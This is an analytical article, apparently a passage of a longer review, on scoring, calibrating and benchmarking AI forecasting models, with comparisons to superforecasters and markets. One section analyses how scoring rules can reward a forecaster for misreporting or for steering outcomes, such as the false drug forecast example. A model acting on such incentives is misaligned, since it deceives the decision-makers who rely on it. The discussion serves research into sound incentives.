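Sometimes no honest forecast exists, because the forecast changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19 in which any single forecast of the probability of many cases is wrong. If the forecast is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many.

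The forecaster can solve this by giving one forecast for each policy, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are right whatever the government does, because they affect cases only through the choice of policy.

But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally still don't encourage correct forecasts, even when conditioning has removed the influence in this way. One reason is that only the forecast for the chosen policy is scored against an outcome. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 5%, and a doctor prescribes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the doctor chooses A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster instead gives A 0% and B 5%, the doctor chooses B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.0475. The false forecast for A adds no penalty because nobody takes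 that drug.

One solution is to reward the forecaster for the outcome the decision-maker wants, in addition to giving it a proper score. In the drug example, adding a point for each cure gives RLCR's formula. The forecaster's expected reward is then 0.6² = 0.36 if the doctor chooses A and 0.05² = 0.0025 if the doctor chooses B. However, the developer must specify which outcomes are good, and the model gains an incentive to bring them about. A pure forecaster, which Oesterheld and colleagues discuss as an "oracle AI", is appealing partly because it doesn't pursue goals in the world.

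Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to score only the distance between the forecast, p, and the probability it produces, q. For the Brier score, this means keeping (p − q)² and dropping q(1 − q), so making the event more predictable doesn't improve the score. An unbiased estimate of (p − q)² requires at least two independent outcomes under the same forecast. With outcomes y₁ and y₂, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) equals (p − q)² on average. This could work for a forecast about many similar patients, but not for a one-off event such as an election.

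### Does training reward influence?

These results come from proofs and simulations, not from experiments with language models. Most researchers who train models on real events use past events, which a forecast can't change. The incentive could arise in a system such as FutureWorld, which trains on live events, if people began to act on its forecasts.

Whether a model learns to influence outcomes through its forecasts would also depend on how it is trained. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures lead to or near fixed points, where a forecast matches the probabilities that result from publishing it. One such procedure is repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts. Each round treats those outcomes as given, so the model isn't rewarded for influencing them. GRPO should behave similarly if it compares several forecasts against one outcome,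 since the forecast nearest to the outcome scores highest, whichever one people saw. But a developer who chose between models by their scores on live events would favour those that made events more predictable.

Even when training reaches a fixed point, that point can be harmful. In the bank example, a model that starts below 60% and repeatedly adjusts its forecast to the resulting frequency of bank runs will end up at 10%. If it starts at 65%, it will end up at 90%, where its forecasts are perfectly calibrated but the bank will probably fail.

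## How should calibration be tested, and is training better than correcting the numbers afterwards?

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will almost never have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because ECE counts chance variation as error. Suppose such a forecaster makes 200 forecasts, 20 in each of ten bins. In a typical bin, the share of events that happen will differ from the average forecast by about 7 percentage points, so the ECE will be about 0.07. With 2,000 forecasts, it will be about 0.02. *Future-as-Label* reports an ECE of 0.104 for its trained model on 293 questions. If those forecasts were spread evenly across ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06.

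ECE can also be too low, because opposite errors cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 72% confidence to a group of answers that are right 82% of the time, and 78% to an equally large group that are right 68% of the time. In a single bin from 70% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 75% raises the ECE to 0.10.

Narrower bins don't help when opposite errors occur at the same confidence. Suppose a model says 70% on every question and is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of medical ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its ECE is zero, but it is 20 points overconfident for a doctor who asks it medical questions. Testing each subject separately would reveal this, although each bin would hold fewer questions, so its measured accuracy would vary more by chance.

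### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score separates into three parts:

Brier = Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

Here nₖ is the number of times the forecaster gave the probability fₖ, oₖ is the share of those events that happened, and ō is the share of all n events that happened. The first sum is the calibration error, using squared gaps where ECE uses absolute gaps. The second sum is discrimination, which is larger when events given different probabilities happened at different rates. The last term is the score for forecasting ō every time.

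The table applies this to Forecasters A, B and C from earlier. A always said 30%, B said 90% or 15%, and C exaggerated B's forecasts to 99% or 1%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Score for always stating 30% | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.017 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.137 | 0.79 |

C discriminates as well as B and could match B's Brier score just by changing two numbers.

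Chance also inflates this calibration error, but the inflation is easier to remove than it is with ECE. In a bin of n forecasts with a true rate of p, chance adds about p(1 − p)/n to the squared gap, and an analyst can estimate that amount and subtract it.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so B and C score the same. It can also be high when a model's confidence only separates easy subjects from hard ones. Suppose a model is right on 90% of trivia questions and 30% of medical ones, and gives one confidence to all the trivia answers and a lower one to all the medical answers. With equal numbers of each, its AUROC is 0.81 overall but 0.50 within each subject, so its confidence doesn't help a medical reader decide which answers to check.

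No single number is enough, so a good test would report:

- the Brier score, next to the score for always stating the base rate
- calibration error and a reliability diagram for each subject, with the number of forecasts in each bin
- AUROC for each subject
- accuracy and the share of questions the model declined to answer, since giving up on hard questions can improve the other figures
- the log score, if a forecast of 1% for something that then happens would be very costly

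Comparing a model with a constant forecast of the base rate is often informative, but easy to leave out. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, about 17% of the events happened, so forecasting 17% every time would have scored 0.141. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B did worse, scoring 0.157 and 0.158. Forecasters don't know the exact rate in advance, but they can make a reasonable guess from earlier questions from the same source.

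### Traps in testing on real events

Tests on past events are quick, but the answers can leak through search results or the model's training text. Live tests, in which models forecast events that haven't happened yet, protect best against this, but they are slow, and each question can be used only until its outcome is known. Xu and colleagues say it remains unknown how well tests on frozen archives agree with live ones. The FutureX paper also found that fabricated web pages could mislead agents that search the live web.

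It is hard to measure how much leakage inflates scores. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy often falls as events get further from the end of a model's training data. This could mean that outcomes of the earlier events had leaked, or that the model's knowledge was going out of date. The risk is clearly large for questions generated from news articles, as Chandak and colleagues found before they filtered their questions.

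Another mistake is to count questions that share a cause as independent. Ten questions about tariffs, share prices and interest rates may all depend on the same election. If a test has 300 questions in 30 such groups of ten, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5, it is about as informative as 55 independent questions. *AlphaBet* has 797 dated forecasts in its main test but only 230 events, so it resamples whole events to calculate confidence intervals. If all the errors on an event were the same, treating the forecasts as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be.

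Most tests are also too small to tell good forecasters apart. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of the ten best bots competes against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, with a p-value of 0.935. That implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the result is consistent with a lead of about six points for either side. Confirming that a gap of 0.26 is real would take roughly 600 times as many questions.

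### Comparing forecasts with a market price

A model that forecasts after the market price was recorded can beat that price just by having newer information. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026) measured this effect on ForecastBench, a live benchmark that takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Forecasters see a price that is ten days old when their forecasts are due. On 3,175 resolved questions, the ten-day-old price had a Brier score of 0.0843, while the price on the due date had 0.0767.

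The difference of 0.0076 is large for this benchmark. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, beat the due-date price by only 0.0173 on the 57 resolved market questions from their round.

ForecastBench scores market questions against the due-date price, which is newer than the price forecasters are shown, so anyone who relies on the shown price is at a disadvantage. Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market and that none did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. The article's headline finding is that they lost to the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the due-date price.

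Showing forecasters a price also makes it hard to tell how much of their score comes from their own forecasting. ForecastBench ran its own baseline models with and without the price, and scored them on an index where always saying 50% gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

Index scores from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts date from 2024 and their margin over the market hadn't changed. The index adjusts for the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder.

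### How models now compare with experts and markets

The best AI systems have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters on standard questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench and that GPT-4.5 was the best model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The p-values for a difference were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus gives August scores of 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters.

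The human side of this comparison is weak. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its own comparison gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment adds that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. The humans saw prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

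Metaculus avoids the problem of old forecasts by having people and bots answer the same new questions each season. The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the human and bot teams gave to what happened, and these scores are averaged over all questions.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
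| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is 0.3%. The Pros still did better as individuals in summer 2026, when four of the ten ranked above every bot. Adding more bots to the team lowered its score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

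Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer competition and AI agents held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems. Alexander thinks it is unclear how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

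Models still find it harder to match markets than to match people. Besides the ForecastBench result, Xu and colleagues note that many models lost money in PolyBench, which simulates trades at historical Polymarket prices. Prophet Arena tests models on open market questions and analyses their calibration and trading.

These standings don't show how much training on outcomes contributes. Cassi's system searches for information, combines several models' forecasts and has another model weigh their reasoning. Torchcast, whose three systems led ForecastBench's preliminary table in July, mixes models it has trained with commercial ones. In the more controlled comparison on FutureX questions from March to May 2026, *AlphaBet*'s training clearly improved GLM-4.5-Air, but the model remained slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't have that training.

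### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A developer can also leave the model alone and adjust its probabilities, using a set of questions with known answers that played no part in training. The main methods are:

- **Temperature scaling** divides the log odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%, and 50% stays where it is.
- **Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, so it can also shift all the forecasts up or down.
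- **Isotonic regression** fits a series of steps that never go down as the original forecast rises.
- **A separate classifier** predicts the outcome from other information as well, such as the question's text or the model's internal activity.

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression use only the original number and normally keep forecasts in the same order. They can fix a consistent bias, such as Forecaster C's exaggeration, but can't improve the ranking, except that isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by creating ties. They also can't help the model that gives 70% on both history and medicine, because any formula that turns 70% into 90% for history does the same for medicine. A classifier that reads the question could learn to treat the two subjects differently.

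Dai and colleagues compared several corrections with two models trained by reinforcement learning. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 1,917 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and tested all the methods on 1,614 later questions from the same sites. Their own calibrator, the small language model described earlier, also takes the question as input, which makes it a classifier of sorts. They trained it on about four times as many questions as the other corrections. They also tested the methods on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market that supplied no training data for any of the corrections.

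| Forecaster | Brier, main test | AUROC, main test | ECE, main test | Brier, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.66 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| with Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.66 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.66 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| with the small calibrator | 0.133 | 0.69 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| trained (*Future-as-Label*) | 0.137 | 0.68 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
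| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.63 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| with Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.63 | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.64 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 0.152 |
| with the small calibrator | 0.137 | 0.67 | 0.050 | 0.235 | 0.061 |
| trained (OpenForecaster-8B) | 0.157 | 0.66 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |

On the main test, isotonic regression gave Qwen3-32B the same Brier score as reinforcement learning and gave Qwen3-8B a better one. Training improved the ranking by only two or three points of AUROC, and isotonic regression barely changed it. So most of the improvement from training on these questions was a correction that isotonic regression could also make with much less compute.

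The main test favours the corrections, though, because they were fitted to data from the same two sites just before the test period, while the trained models learned mostly from questions generated from news articles. Most of these scores are also close to 0.141, the score of a constant 17% forecast, so a method could do well just by lowering its forecasts towards the base rate.

The Kalshi results support that explanation. Both Platt scaling and isotonic regression made calibration worse there for both models. The corrected forecasts favored the correct outcome about 82% of the time on the main test but only 60% on Kalshi, which suggests that many more of the Kalshi events happened. If so, a correction that had learned to lower forecasts would lower them too far on Kalshi.

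Training didn't reliably avoid this problem. OpenForecaster-8B did better on Kalshi than the model it started from, but the *Future-as-Label* model did worse than untrained Qwen3-32B on every measure except accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.258, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%.

The small calibrator did best overall and also improved calibration on Kalshi, but it depended heavily on the larger models' forecasts. When it saw only the question, it scored 0.140 on the main test, about the same as the constant forecast. Giving it the larger model's reasoning as well made almost no difference.

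Developers can also correct a trained model's probabilities. Isotonic regression improved OpenForecaster-8B's Brier score from 0.157 to 0.139, and the small calibrator improved it to 0.136 and raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. For the *Future-as-Label* model, isotonic regression helped slightly (0.137 to 0.134) and Platt scaling made calibration worse. A reinforcement learning result is therefore more convincing if the trained model still beats the original after both get the same correction. On the main test, with isotonic regression applied to both, the trained models led by only 0.002 or 0.003.

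Averaging repeated forecasts is another simple alternative to training, and unlike isotonic regression it can improve the ranking. The average of ten forecasts from untrained Qwen3-32B had an AUROC of 0.70, higher than the trained model's 0.68, although its ECE was still 0.097. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties, since a model that writes round percentages gives many questions the same forecast, and averaging can separate them. Averaging and then applying isotonic regression would be a stronger baseline than either alone, but would take ten times as much compute per question.

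None of this evidence compares training with later correction on equal terms. Xu and colleagues call for a comparison in which training and an external calibrator use the same model, data and computing budget, because training may otherwise get credit for fixing a distortion that a simpler calibrator could remove. Damani and colleagues' comparison of RLCR with a classifier is closer to equal, since both started from the same base model.

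Training has a clearer advantage in long text, where there is often no number to adjust. If a paragraph calls one claim "certain" and another "likely", Platt scaling can't change either word. A developer could have another model find each claim, estimate its probability and rewrite the sentence. But that adds work to every response, and the rewriting model still needs a reliable way to tell which claims are likely to be wrong.
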